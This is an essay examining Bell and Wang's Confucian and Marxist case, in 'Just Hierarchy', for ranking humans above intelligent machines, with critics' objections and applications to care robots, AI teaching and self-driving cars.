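# Bell and Wang's Confucian Case for Ranking Humans above Intelligent Machines

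## The book and its test for a justified hierarchy

*Just Hierarchy: Why Social Hierarchies Matter in China and the Rest of the World* is a work of political philosophy by Daniel A. Bell and Wang Pei. Princeton University Press published it in March 2020, and a paperback followed on 10 May 2022. Bell and Wang argue that some rankings are morally right, including some that put one person above another, and that theorists who reject hierarchy as such have neglected to ask which ones. They examine five kinds of relation. The last is between humans and intelligent machines, and here they defend the starkest ranking in the book, that machines should serve humans as slaves serve a master.

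Bell is a Canadian political theorist who had lived in China for nearly two decades when the book came out. He was dean of the School of Political Science and Public Administration at Shandong University from 2017 to 2022, and by May 2026 he was Chair Professor of Political Theory at the University of Hong Kong. Wang earned her doctorate at Tsinghua University and was an assistant professor at Fudan University in Shanghai in 2020. She now teaches Chinese history and culture at the University of Hong Kong, where her listed interests include phenomenology, Emmanuel Levinas and Carl Jung.

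Wang trained in a radical French philosophy with strong feminist and egalitarian commitments, while Bell defended a Confucian tradition that progressives had long denounced as patriarchal. In an essay for the magazine *Persuasion*, they say that each moved some way towards the other, and they call the result "progressive conservatism". They wrote the book together, but Bell credits Wang with the chapter on machines, which sets out the book's harshest hierarchy. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), Bell presents his examples as inspired by that chapter.

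### What counts as a hierarchy

On page 8, Bell and Wang define a hierarchy as a relation in which the parties differ and rank higher or lower by some attribute. In a social hierarchy, individuals or groups rank, openly or tacitly, on something their society prizes. A just hierarchy also passes a moral test. Michael Auslin, reviewing the book for Law & Liberty, quotes Bell and Wang as seeking "morally justified rankings of people or groups with respect to valued social dimensions."

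This wording suits people better than machines. Nobody would say that a carpenter outranks a hammer, so to place machines in a hierarchy, Bell and Wang have to treat them as enough like participants in social relations to hold a rank, and then give them the lowest one. Some people might want to rank them higher. Palladium's *The Case for Hierarchy* (2020), an essay drawn from the book, opens with an imaginary country named Equality. Its people ignore age, class and office when they deal with one another, treat every other country as an equal whatever its size or wealth, and extend the same respect to animals and even to intelligent machines.

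Bell and Wang explicitly argue against the view that "all social relations should be equal". According to Nalei Chen's (2021) review of *Just Hierarchy*, they object that large communities cannot organise themselves without some hierarchy, and that attempts to abolish every hierarchy end in moral disaster. Their main example is China's Cultural Revolution. They still accept that citizens have equal basic moral and legal status, and they condemn rankings by race, sex or caste. In a passage that Qin Zhu (2023) quotes in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, they say the real choice is between a society whose hierarchies perpetuate unjust power and one whose hierarchies "serve morally desirable purposes".

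Chen doubts that any contemporary philosopher holds the view Bell and Wang argue against. Social egalitarians want as much equality as a society can manage, which is compatible with some hierarchy, just as a pacifist can work for peace without wanting it if it required human extinction. This seems right, and it means the refutation achieves less than it appears to. Showing that some hierarchies must exist doesn't settle whether any particular one is just.

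In Chinese, Wang and Bell call the kind of hierarchy they defend *zhengxu* (正序). The ordinary word for rank or grade, *dengji* (等级), can refer to a caste or a civil-service grade and implies no approval. *Zhengxu* combines *zheng*, "correct" or "upright", with *xu*, "order" or "sequence", a traditional word for the precedence of older over younger. The term appears in the Chinese title of their 2021 article in the *Journal of Sun Yat-sen University*, 以年龄为基础的家庭正序:辩护及其限定, whose English title is "Age-Based Hierarchy in the Family: A Defense and Qualifications". Unlike the English "hierarchy", *zhengxu* refers only to good rankings, so it avoids some unwelcome associations. But if a *zhengxu* is just by definition, the dispute becomes whether a given ranking, such as that of a father over his adult son, deserves the name.

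The family article is one of a small group of Chinese pieces related to the book. The University of Hong Kong's publication list includes a 2019 article by Wang in *Dongfang Journal*, published the year before the English edition, on equality, difference and hierarchy "from the perspective of progressive conservatism". In 2021 she and Bell published "Beyond Equality" in *Beijing Culture Review*. Wang was first author of both that article and the family article. Machines do not appear in any of these titles. Wang took up that subject in Chinese without Bell, in a 2023 article for *China Reading Weekly* about whether a chatbot can fall in love.

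### Five relations, five principles

Bell and Wang take their method from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who called for a pluralistic approach to justice. In a passage of the book that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, they deny that one principle of justice suits all times and places, and argue that different principles of hierarchy ought to govern different kinds of relation. Bell gave a reason in an interview, the Center on National Security's *Just Hierarchies in China and as Model for Other Nations* (2020). Bad hierarchies, he said, all have the same structure, since they benefit the powerful and oppress the weak. Good ones are more complex and vary with the relation. On Warp, Weft, and Way, a blog about Chinese philosophy, the two authors gave the principle for each:

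- **Intimates:** a hierarchy is just if the roles shift, as when the young in a family grow old.
- **Rulers and citizens:** a hierarchy is just if the rulers serve the people and the two sides trust each other.
- **States:** a hierarchy is just if both the stronger and the weaker country gain from it.
- **Humans and animals:** the principle is subordination without cruelty, so humans may rank above animals and use them but may not treat them cruelly.
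- **Humans and machines:** the principle is a master-slave relation, in which machines exist only to serve human ends.

Each line summarizes a chapter. In the chapter on intimates, Bell and Wang discuss lovers, drawing on the *Kama Sutra*, and argue that employers should treat housekeepers like members of the family. The chapter on rulers uses the Chinese Communist Party as its example, though they concede that the reality falls far short of the ideal. For states, they favour two regional hierarchies, one under the United States and one under China. Bell told his interviewer that the animal principle has "pretty radical implications" for eating meat, because people raise almost all farmed animals in very cruel conditions.

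This pluralism lets readers judge each claim separately. A reader can think Bell and Wang are wrong about the Communist Party, or about lovers, and still agree that machines should serve humans. Likewise, a good argument for the authority of grandparents does not support a claim about software, which needs its own premises.

However, the first four principles all place a condition on the stronger party for the sake of the weaker. In the same interview, Bell described the Confucian tradition as one that justifies hierarchy when "those with power serve those without power with compassion." In the fifth relation, machines serve humans, and the roles must never change. A change of roles makes a family hierarchy acceptable, but Bell fears one here because advanced AI could turn humans into the slaves. The ranking of humans over machines therefore cannot be justified by its benefit to the machines.

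### The Confucian ideas behind the principles

Humaneness (*ren*, 仁) is the central Confucian virtue, a care for others that people learn first in the family. Bell translates it as compassion in the 2020 interview. In his 2026 essay he describes the Confucian good life as one of humane and harmonious relations, "starting with the family and extending outwards."

Traditionally, those relations are the five cardinal relationships, which Zhu lists as parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Most of them are unequal. They also build on one another, since a person who has learned to be a good son or daughter has a model for being a loyal minister. Bell and Wang also have five relations, but different ones. They group parents, spouses and siblings together as intimates, and broaden ruler and minister to rulers and citizens. They drop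 friendship, because friends have roughly equal standing, and add states, animals and machines.

As Bell reads the classics, children do not owe their parents blind obedience. Parents have a claim to authority only if they are reasonably rational and compassionate and are committed to self-improvement. Even young children are obliged to criticise a parent who does wrong, as long as they do it in the right way.

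Graded love is the Confucian view that our obligations are strongest to those closest to us and weaken with distance. In the chapter on machines, Bell and Wang write that people have a duty to extend love beyond those closest to them, but that nobody expects them to extend the same emotions and responsibilities to strangers, "and even less so to nonhuman forms of life" (p. 190). This partiality conflicts with any morality that counts everyone's interests equally.

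Classical Confucians rarely discussed machines, so Bell and Wang have to extend these ideas to them. Graded love can explain why people have only weak duties towards machines, but it does not give people a right to their total service. A person owes less to a stranger in a distant city than to family, but that does not make the stranger anyone's servant. Bell and Wang's summary on Warp, Weft, and Way reflects this difference. It names Confucian ethics as the main source for the chapters on intimates and on animals, but the thinker it names for the chapter on machines is Marx.

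Other scholars dispute whether Confucians should defend hierarchy. Elena Ziliotti (2022), in *Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism*, points to a long line of dissent. Kang Youwei, a reformer at the end of the Qing dynasty, imagined a community without distinctions of class, family or profession. Among living philosophers, Ranjoo Herr bases equal dignity on the capacity for moral self-cultivation that the early texts ascribe to everyone. Tongdong Bai is closer to Bell and Wang, but he defends hierarchy only in politics. *Can Confucianism Morally Justify Just Hierarchies?* questions whether Confucianism supports the book's practical conclusions, without disputing the conclusions themselves. It argues that Bell and Wang misread filial piety, so their argument for age-based hierarchy in the family is invalid, and that their arguments about government and international order fit Mohism, an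 ancient rival of Confucianism, better than Confucianism. That would be awkward for Bell and Wang as Confucians, but an argument can be good even if it fits another school better.

### Power, status and identity

Ziliotti's main objection is to Bell and Wang's definition of "hierarchy", a word people use for two things. In a functional hierarchy, the members of a group divide up tasks, and some have more power to decide than others. A social hierarchy also ranks the members themselves by status. Bell and Wang define hierarchy in the social sense, and Ziliotti reads them as defending inequalities of status as well as of responsibility. But many of their arguments support only a functional hierarchy. Democratic voters hand officials a great deal of power without regarding them as superior people. Anyone who defends a social hierarchy therefore has to show why those who decide should also have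 higher status.

The gap is easiest to see in the family. Bell and Wang hold that a family does well to have a "decider" with the final say when its members disagree, and on page 52 they give four reasons why this should usually be an elder. Elders have earned gratitude for their past loving work for the family. They are also likely to know more, to have better emotional intelligence and to control their sexual urges better. But if elderly parents lose the capacity to make decisions, the hierarchy reverses and the adult children take charge. Ziliotti asks what has reversed. If only the power to decide has passed to the children, the hierarchy was functional all along. If status has passed to them too, then frail parents have become their children's moral inferiors, which no Confucian could welcome and Bell and Wang surely do not intend.

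The four reasons partly solve this problem. Three of them concern judgement and lapse when judgement fails, but the debt of thanks remains. A mother with dementia has still raised her children, and she can keep her higher standing in the family while her daughter manages the money and speaks to the doctors. This is an attractive picture of old age, but Bell and Wang can accept it only if they separate standing from authority, as Ziliotti asks them to. It also weakens their principle for intimates, because the roles in this family shift while the mother's status does not change, so the shifting cannot be what justifies her status.

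Two other critics doubt that shifting roles could do so in any case. Sun (2023), in *Reforming Unjust Hierarchies*, argues that Bell and Wang confuse hierarchical organisations with hierarchical societies. A caste system not only holds people in fixed positions but also sends a demeaning message to those in the lower ones, and letting people trade places would not change that. Chen raises a similar worry about lovers. Bell and Wang fear that male dominance in bed will carry over into daytime life, and they recommend that partners take turns. Chen replies that if dominance is a bad habit, taking turns may teach it to both partners.

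Ziliotti adds an empirical argument. Hierarchical Confucians value social hierarchy for its results, above all people's material well-being and moral growth, so evidence about results can count against their view. She cites research suggesting that social hierarchies harm the health of people treated as inferior and lower their self-esteem, which hampers their moral development. This is a serious objection to the first two chapters of the book, but it doesn't apply to the last one as long as machines have no health or self-esteem.

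Her distinction between power and status does apply to machines. An engineer can keep the power to switch a system off while leaving its moral standing open, just as a daughter can control the bank account without outranking her mother. The master-slave relation combines power with higher status. Zhu takes from the book the advice that designers should treat AI systems merely as tools and give them a lower moral standing than humans. But even a strong argument that humans must stay in control shows only that they should hold the power, so giving machines a lower standing requires a separate argument about what machines are.

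The journal *Ethical Perspectives* published Sun's article and several others on the book, followed in 2023 by a twenty-page *Response to Critics*. The most unusual contribution is Moeller's Daoist article, *Hierarchy and Identity* (2022). Moeller notes that "just" in the book's title can mean "merely" as well as "fair", and argues that hierarchies are seldom merely hierarchies. In a Confucian setting, where people live through their roles, rank determines who a person is. Hierarchies in modern institutions differ in this respect. Writing from what he calls an amoral perspective, Moeller is troubled more by people taking their ranks too seriously than by inequality. He thinks they would be more at ease if they recognised those ranks as contingent and declined to internalise them.

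Bell and Wang could not simply accept this advice about the family. In the Confucian view, a son who treats being a son as a part he happens to be playing has missed the point of the relationship. They could accept it more readily about office, since a minister who does not identify too closely with his rank may well serve better. With machines, Moeller's concern applies only to the people who command them. A system without a self has no identity for its rank to fix in place, but people who command it all day may come to think of themselves as masters.

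## Why machines should serve and humans should rule

Of the five rankings in *Just Hierarchy*, the one that puts humans above machines is the easiest to accept. Rennix and Robinson (2020), in *Can Hierarchy Be Justified?*, reject the book's hierarchies between intimates, citizens and states, but they say "sure" to this one. Writing as leftists in the magazine *Current Affairs*, they suspect that Bell and Wang included the easy cases of animals and machines to make readers more willing to rank some people above others. If so, the tactic fits poorly with the book's own pluralism, under which a good case for ranking humans above machines does not support the Communist Party. Still, the ranking gets little scrutiny because almost everyone accepts it, and it rests partly on a claim about machines that could stop being true.

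### The argument step by step

In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. People build machines to serve human interests.
2. Machines have no consciousness and no feelings.
3. Nobody can wrong a thing that feels nothing, so people may use machines wholly as means to human ends.
4. The reverse relation, in which humans serve machines, would be a disaster.

Bell and Wang conclude that humans should be the masters and machines the slaves.

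The first three steps are neither Confucian nor Marxist. The first is a fact about tools. In Chen's (2021) summary of the chapter, Bell and Wang infer from this fact that machines "should remain our slaves". That conclusion doesn't follow from the first step alone, because farmers breed turkeys to serve human interests, and Bell and Wang still think it wrong to treat a turkey cruelly. The second step, a claim about minds, and the third, a moral principle, together distinguish the machine from the turkey. Graded love, the Confucian idea closest to the subject, explains only why people would owe machines little.

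The fourth step is partly Marxist. The philosopher Stephen Angle posted the end of his review on a blog, in *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, and Bell replied underneath that fear of this reversal had prompted the chapter. He pointed out that Marx had criticised machines under capitalism for enslaving workers. Zhu connects the chapter to another source, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who fears that very intelligent systems could turn on humans and use them as resources for their own goals. Bell and Wang think this is a danger only in the long term. Until then, they expect AI to cause ethical dilemmas but no catastrophe.

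In his reply, Bell conflates two kinds of servitude. Marx's mill worker keeps pace with a loom that has no goals, and the mill's owner gains. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine has its own goals and pursues them in ways that harm humans. A change of ownership might free the mill worker, but it would not stop a hostile superintelligence, an artificial system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.

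Either danger alone is a good reason for humans to keep power over machines. But only the second and third steps of Bell and Wang's argument support giving machines a low standing.

### Higher communism

Bell and Wang also give an openly Marxist reason for wanting machine servants. In higher communism, Marx's ideal society, machines do the necessary labour and people are free to develop their abilities. Bell and Wang describe people in such a society as "free to develop as we see fit" (pp. 182–183, quoted by Zhu).

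On page 184, Bell and Wang argue that capitalists cannot profit from exploited labour alone. To stay ahead of their rivals, they must "constantly revolutionize the means of production", so machinery keeps improving until it can produce the large material surplus that communism requires. AI matters because it could be more efficient than any earlier technology, and so free people from the burdensome work that capitalism demands of them.

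In his 2026 essay, Bell says that Confucians and communists both want freedom from material necessity but differ about what should follow it. Confucians look forward to humane and harmonious relations, while communists look forward to creative work. He admits that the same task can be either necessary or creative work. Driving is a boring necessity for most people, but it can be creative for someone training to race.

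Bell and Wang get the slave metaphor by reversing Marx's complaint about capitalism. Bell concedes in his reply to Angle that Marx "said hardly anything about higher communism" and never explicitly described its machines as slaves. The ideal does not need the metaphor, since a society could leave mining and laundry to machines without holding any view about their rank. Higher communism also assumes that a machine able to do all the necessary labour would feel nothing while doing it. If some of that labour turned out to need a mind that can feel, the ideal would depend on a new class of labourers, which Marx surely did not intend.

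### Aristotle's two defences of slavery

The comparison between machines and slaves is much older than Marx. As Bell reads him, Aristotle defended slavery because the technology of his day was backward, and recognised that nobody would need slaves if advanced machines could do the work. Bell places this discussion in the book's first chapter. Michael Auslin, in Law & Liberty's *Justifying Control*, associates Aristotle's defence of slavery with the last part of the book, where he finds Confucian teachings set firmly against it. He also describes the chapter on machines as heavily influenced by Marxist readings.

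But Aristotle had a second defence of slavery, which better machines would not weaken. *False Frankensteins* (Sabl 2001), an essay about the moral harms of commanding computers, sets it out. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature because they lacked the part of the soul that deliberates, and that they resembled tools or extensions of the master's body. Bell and Wang would never say this of any human being, but their argument about machines has the same form. It infers from a missing capacity that the owner may rule for the owner's benefit. Unlike Aristotle's claim about people, which was false, their claim about machines may well be true.

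Sabl also takes up a problem that the scholar Nicholas Smith found in Aristotle. A master shares his reason with his slave, but a slave who has learned to follow reasons no longer fits the description that justified owning him. Sabl thinks programmers would face the same problem if they seriously tried to teach a computer to reason. They could not justify using the computer for drudgery while teaching it, because "education rules out despotism." In 2001 he could treat this as a distant prospect because computers were, as programmers liked to say, stupid. Chatbots now hold long conversations and work through hard problems. Bell and Wang can reply, as Aristotle could not, that a machine might reason well without feeling anything. But this reply makes their case depend even more on their second step, which concerns feeling.

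### The same conclusion without Confucius

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion ten years before the book, in a 2010 chapter called "Robots Should Be Slaves". According to Zhu, Bryson chose the word "slaves" to shock people out of treating robots as human, and she has no sympathy with the dehumanisation that slavery involved. She proposes that robots should be "servants you own", as distinct from people you own. In her view, humans should decide robots' goals and behaviour, and nobody should describe a robot as a person or hold it legally or morally responsible for its actions.

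Bryson agrees with Bell and Wang that robots are valuable because they extend human abilities and serve human goals. But while Bell and Wang fear that machines will end up in charge, Bryson fears that people will spend time, money and concern on robots at the expense of other people, and that treating robots as human will make it easier to dehumanise real humans. She doesn't draw on Marx or Confucius, which suggests that the core of the master-slave claim doesn't depend on them.

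Bell and Wang already say in a note in the book that the slave metaphor is inexact, and Bell has since softened the language, suggesting in his reply to Angle that "master-servant" might have been better. But servants have claims on their employers, and in the first chapter Bell and Wang ask employers to treat housekeepers like members of the family. If machines exist only to serve human ends, "slave" is the more accurate word, because it implies no duty to the one who serves.

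Zhu's own objection is one of the few aimed directly at the chapter on machines. Some robots have to seem human to do their job. A robot that works with autistic children, for example, is often built to look and act like a companion, and a child may come to see it as an agent. Parents and doctors may then defer to it, or pay less attention to the child's treatment, because they assume the robot knows better. Zhu argues that such a robot is no longer merely a tool, since it changes the relationship between the adults and the child. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save robots that detect mines.

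Zhu replies on Bell and Wang's behalf that engineers can make a robot's limits visible. They can let it fail at or refuse certain tasks, make it demand the user's attention, or avoid giving it a human name. This would help with misplaced trust. The objection concerns how people see machines, though, and a robot that feels nothing can still fool everyone in a hospital. It shows that the hierarchy is hard to maintain in practice, but it doesn't refute any of the four steps.

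### A machine that can suffer

If a machine could suffer, the second step would fail for that machine. Bell and Wang already have a principle for creatures that feel and rank below humans, subordination without cruelty, and their reasons for it seem to cover such a machine too. *Is Daniel a Monster?* (Ebert, Giroux and colleagues, 2022), a critique of the chapter on animals, quotes page 153, where Bell and Wang say we have a duty to avoid cruelty because animals can suffer and because people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be cruel to humans. Neither reason requires a biological body. On page 165, Bell and Wang add that animals "are ends in themselves who have their own goals and can suffer". If this were true of a machine, it could not exist only to serve human ends.

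Bell and Wang call it "intuitively obvious" that people owe more to animals with human-like traits such as intelligence, empathy and self-consciousness (p. 154), so they would test a medicine on a rat before an ape. By this standard, a machine that could feel and reasoned better than an ape would rank above the ape, and a superintelligence that could feel might rank above humans. This case should not seem far-fetched to them, since Bell writes that advanced machines "may become more human-like in the future".

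Bell and Wang would surely refuse to rank intelligent machines above humans. They could say that humans come first because of their ties to one another, which fits graded love. But they would then have to explain why intelligence stops counting when it would count against humans. Ebert and colleagues raise a related problem. If greater intelligence gives an animal a higher moral status, it is unclear why the same should not hold among people, who also differ in intelligence.

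Ebert and colleagues' criticisms of how Bell and Wang defend the animal principle also apply to machines, though they did not write about machine minds. Bell and Wang argue, for example, that animals cannot have equal rights because people do not feel equal outrage when someone violates those rights. Ebert and colleagues reply that these feelings reflect the customs in dispute. Feelings about machines are an even worse guide, because people can pity a cute robot that has no inner life and might feel nothing for a program suffering on a rack of servers.

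Ebert and colleagues also criticize Bell and Wang for never defining cruelty. The book describes Bell whacking his cat Didi for biting him, and Didi spending his last two weeks in terrible pain. Another cat leapt from a twenty-second-floor window after someone sprayed him with water for scratching the furniture. Bell and Wang express some guilt and regret, but do not regard the cats' treatment as cruel. Ebert and colleagues conclude that, for Bell and Wang, whether suffering is cruel depends on whether it is necessary for human ends that they consider reasonable. This standard would protect a machine even less than a cat, because its owner could say that the machine exists to serve human ends. The principle provides no way to tell whether it is cruel to erase a system in the middle of a task or run thousands of copies of it on tedious work.

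Even a clear ranking of humans above machines does not settle how humans may treat machines. Ebert and colleagues point to two philosophers, Jeff McMahan and Shelly Kagan, who also reject equality between humans and animals but still condemn the ordinary practice of eating meat. Someone could likewise rank humans above a machine that can feel and still deny that anyone may keep it as a slave.

As of 2026, research has not settled whether any AI system is conscious. Researchers check AI systems for features that scientific theories link to consciousness in people, but the theories differ on which features matter. They also test whether a language model can report accurately on its own internal states, but even an accurate report would not prove that the model feels anything. A chatbot's remarks about its feelings are weak evidence either way, because it learned to produce them from human writing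 and its developers then shaped them through further training. The second step may therefore be true of every existing machine, but nobody can be sure of it, and Bell and Wang use it to support a ranking that is meant to be permanent.

The best way to repair the argument is probably to turn its premise into a rule that builders should make only machines that cannot be wronged. Bryson's advice against humanising robots is similar. But builders have no reliable way to test whether they are obeying the rule.

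Sabl considers another possible solution, a machine that can reason but lacks the spirit to rebel or claim rights. He recalls David Hume's view that if humans lived among rational creatures too weak to resist them, they would owe those creatures humane treatment but not justice. This is close to subordination without cruelty. Sabl answers that Hume was describing creatures that happened to exist. Building them on purpose, he argues, would mean creating beings that understood their claim to better treatment and ensuring that they could never press it.

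### What mastery does to the master

Sabl calls such a project "a training in cruelty", and his deeper concern is with the people who give the orders. He wrote his essay nineteen years before the book, so he was not replying to Bell and Wang, but it poses a problem for their argument because he accepts their second step. Computers as he knew them felt no pain and had no will, so the usual arguments against slavery, which concern the slave, do not apply to them. That leaves some older arguments about how owning slaves harms the owner.

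Hegel held that the slave learns how the world works by working on it, while the master only enjoys the product and grows ignorant and dependent. Sabl illustrates this with sorting a list. A clerk sorting cards soon discovers that it helps to split them into A to L and M to Z before putting each half in order. The programmer who writes a fast sorting method understands what the clerk knows and improves on it. The person who clicks "sort addresses" in an email program knows less than either, and may not even realise that sorting is difficult.

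This shows a real drawback, but any division of labour has it. Most people cannot repair their own cars, and this does not debase them. In his review, Angle sympathises with the scholar Aaron Stalnaker's complaint that many modern societies treat dependence as a kind of sickness. Relying on a surgeon is not shameful, and relying on a sorting program seems no worse.

The worry about character is harder to dismiss. A reviewer for the journal that published Sabl's essay objected that owning slaves debases the owner because it wrongs the slave, so an owner who wrongs no one should not be debased. Sabl replied that the owner's state of mind matters too. A man who acts out violence against a doll injures nobody, but society would have reason for concern if millions of men preferred to spend their time this way.

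Bell and Wang cannot easily reject this, because they twice rely on the same kind of reasoning. In the chapter on animals, they argue that compassion for cute animals can make people kinder to vulnerable humans. Their worry about male dominance in bed, which Chen turned against them, also assumes that habits carry over. If habits spread from pets to people and from the bedroom to the rest of life, they could also spread from a talking machine to a colleague or a child.

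How far habits spread is an empirical question, and Ebert and colleagues note that Bell and Wang regard the evidence about animals as unsettled. The risk presumably depends on how human the machine seems. A person who spends the day giving orders to a polite, fluent assistant is practising something closer to command than a person who switches on a dishwasher. Sabl's remedy is to treat the computer as a tool and to learn its use as a craft. He would accept that machines should serve but reject the picture of a master and a slave, because it encourages the illusion that the computer is nearly human.

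### Kinship instead of mastery

Angle ends his review by recommending a different approach altogether, based on the *Western Inscription*, a short text by the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai that calls heaven and earth our parents, all people our siblings and all things our companions. Angle suggests thinking of everything in the cosmos as related by degrees of kinship. Care, reciprocity and mutual learning would guide these relations. Some hierarchy would remain, but he would prefer to call it humane or harmonious.

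He offers this as an alternative to the book's general outlook and doesn't single out machines in the closing passage. Bell responds by asking how Zhang Zai's view would change the book's conclusions about animals, and says it strikes him as obscure, perhaps because of his own "modernist" bias against metaphysical claims. Bell doesn't apply the view to machines in his reply either.

The proposal has the clear advantage of not depending on whether machines are conscious, so it would still hold if one turned out to be. It is also more recognisably Confucian than the master-slave relation, which places no obligations on the master. But if all things are companions, so are hammers and gravel, and the view needs some way to determine how close a particular machine is to us. Consciousness would be an obvious criterion, but using it would again require us to ask whether machines are conscious.

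Family roles also change over time, as grown children eventually take charge of their parents. If people came to regard advanced machines as something like their children, they would have to expect the machines to take charge one day. Bell and Wang wrote the chapter to prevent this outcome.

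## Which machines Confucian ethics would welcome

On pages 190 to 193 of *Just Hierarchy*, Bell and Wang turn from Marx to Confucian ethics to consider which machines people should build. Ranking humans above machines does not settle this question. A robot that nurses an old man and a robot that mines copper could both be obedient servants, but the nursing robot might come between the man and his children.

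### The criterion

Bell and Wang judge a technology by its effect on people's constitutive commitments. These are the ties and obligations that make a person who they are, such as those of a child to a parent. In their view, a political community should support technologies that help people meet these commitments and restrict those that displace them. Ziliotti (2021), in *Review of Daniel Bell and Wang Pei, Just Hierarchy*, says they hope that AI will take over some of the socially necessary work and that people will use their freedom to develop communal ties.

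Higher communism leaves open what people will do with that freedom. A painter in such a society might spend every day in her studio and not visit her father for a year. She would be developing her abilities as she sees fit, so nothing would be wrong by Marx's ideal. A Confucian would say that she is failing as a daughter, and that she no longer has a job as an excuse. Marx's ideal also gives no reason to treat nursing a parent differently from doing the laundry, since both are necessary labour that a machine might take over.

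Bell and Wang therefore keep Marx's account of what machines should free people from and add a Confucian account of how people should use that freedom. They don't think Confucianism is enough by itself either. In his reply to Angle's review, Bell calls the tradition rich and diverse but "not sufficient".

The criterion differs from the usual Western way of assessing technology. According to Zhu, Western assessments look for violations of individual values such as privacy and liberty, often with a checklist. A companion robot that an old woman has chosen and that keeps her data safe could pass every item on such a list but still fail Bell and Wang's test if her son stopped visiting.

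But the son might have stopped visiting even without the robot, or he might use the hours it saves him to visit more often. The same machine can support one family's ties and weaken another's, so a government applying the criterion would need to know how most people use the machine. Many technologies, such as a better spreadsheet, presumably have little effect on anyone's commitments. The criterion works best for machines that are directly involved in a relationship, which Bell and Wang discuss most fully.

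### Robots that care for parents

Bell and Wang contrast two technologies (pp. 192–193). They would support the first, which frees people from socially necessary work so that they can more easily spend time caring for their parents "with love and compassion". They would restrict the second, a cute robot that takes over all the children's caring obligations. The parents become convinced that it truly cares about them and end up caring more about it than about their own children.

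In the second case, the children stop doing what they owe their parents, and the parents believe something false about the robot. Either harm can occur without the other. A machine that fed and washed an old man without simulating affection might still let his children stay away for months, and a charming robot might deceive a widow whose children visit every day.

Bell's 2026 essay concentrates on the second harm, the "illusion of emotional attachment between humans and machines", and suggests that designers could make care robots ugly rather than cute. This remedy is milder than the book's restriction, because families could still have the robot. However, it would not bring the children back, and it might not prevent the attachment either. The Asian Review of Books mentions that Bell and Wang themselves observe, in their chapter on animals, that "ugly pets can also be cute". The soldiers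 who reportedly risked their lives for mine-detecting robots presumably did not do so because of the robots' looks. People become attached to things that help them and stay with them, and care robots are meant to do both.

Most real machines fall between the two cases. A robot that lifts a frail man out of bed does part of the work of care. It displaces his daughter if lifting him was part of how she cared for him, but not if it was a chore that left her too tired to talk to him. Bell and Wang's wording suggests that they would look at what remains for the child to do, since the robot they object to relieves the child of *all* caring obligations. That seems a sensible test, though a child could also withdraw in small steps that each looked harmless.

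Some people have no children, or have children who treat them badly. For them the cute robot displaces little, and restricting it would not protect a loving relationship. Bell and Wang could allow an exception, as Bell does for teaching in places where no human teacher is available. A parent who has loving children but prefers the robot is a harder case. A liberal would let her choose, but Bell and Wang would not, because they think she and her children would both lose something that her preference does not reflect.

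*What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* reaches a similar position but pays more attention to the parent's faults. It supports robots that strengthen important relationships and opposes using them to reinforce a patient's preferences when this damages those relationships or the patient's ability to act morally. It also draws on the Confucian duty to remonstrate with elders who do wrong. That duty adds a reason for concern about the cute robot, even without any illusion. A daughter may tell her father that he is being cruel to his sister, but a robot built to please him probably won't.

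### Teaching by AI

Bell and Wang apply the same criterion to schools. According to Zhu, they would encourage AI-aided teaching if it helps students learn, but not if it undermines the personal ties between teacher and student that sustain a lifelong commitment to learning.

Bell described these ties in more detail in 2026. The Confucian ideal is one-on-one teaching by someone who gains the student's trust, adapts the curriculum to the student's needs and interests, and sets a good example. Teacher and student also share rituals, such as eating, drinking and singing after class, which create a sense of mutual care. Bell concludes that an AI cannot replace a human teacher and should be a second choice for places where circumstances rule out a human one. A communist would be more welcoming of AI teachers, provided they helped students realise their creative potential and did not displace human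 creativity. Bell's example is a composer who uses AI to improve a piece of music.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because few students have a teacher like this. In a class of forty, one-on-one teaching is rare and everyone follows the same curriculum. Adapting lessons to one student is also the part of Bell's ideal that software can most plausibly supply. The AI does better by this criterion if it explains fractions and marks exercises while the teacher spends the saved hours with students. It would then resemble the care technology that Bell and Wang consider good. If the school used the AI to employ fewer teachers, the AI would be closer to the cute robot, even if test scores rose.

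### Self-driving cars and deference

Bell and Wang welcome self-driving cars if passengers spend their free time in the car on people close to them, for example on a video call with a parent. They also ask how such cars should treat one another.

Philosophers have mostly discussed how a self-driving car should act when every option will hurt someone. *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) proposes a Confucian solution to one version of this problem. Zhu describes another proposal, in which the car learns its driver's habits and lets the driver set its ethical preferences. Bell and Wang reject this proposal, although it appears to give drivers liberty, because many such cars will share the road and one driver's choices will affect the others. A considerate owner whose car keeps giving way to reckless ones will feel unfairly treated and start to behave worse.

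Bell and Wang want deference (*rang*, 让), or yielding to others, to be reciprocal. Zhu interprets this to mean that every self-driving car might defer to others by default.

To see why free choice could fail, suppose two cars meet where a road narrows, and each either yields or pushes ahead. The delays below are invented for illustration.

| | The other car yields | The other car pushes |
|---|---|---|
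| **Your car yields** | You wait 1 second | You wait 2 seconds |
| **Your car pushes** | You wait 0 seconds | You wait 4 seconds |

If every car yields, everyone waits 1 second. But an owner who then switches to pushing waits 0 seconds, so others have a reason to copy him. Let *p* be the share of cars that push. A yielding car waits 1 + *p* seconds on average, and a pushing car waits 4*p* seconds. Pushing is faster as long as 4*p* is less than 1 + *p*, which is true until a third of the cars push. At that point both kinds of car wait 1.33 seconds on average, a third longer than if every car yielded, even though each owner made a sensible choice.

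Considerate owners cannot fix this by retaliating, since a car that pushes when the other car pushes waits 4 seconds instead of 2. Making deference the default would not be enough if owners could change it, because the first owner to switch would still save a second. Deference would have to be compulsory, or at least hard to turn off.

The numbers support Bell and Wang's conclusion that manners on the road should not be left to each owner, but they don't show that deference is the best common rule. If the law instead gave one car priority at each meeting, that car would wait 0 seconds and the other 2, which again averages 1. An ordinary right-of-way rule would do just as well in this example, and it needs no Confucian justification. Bell and Wang's preference for deference therefore has to rest on its moral value.

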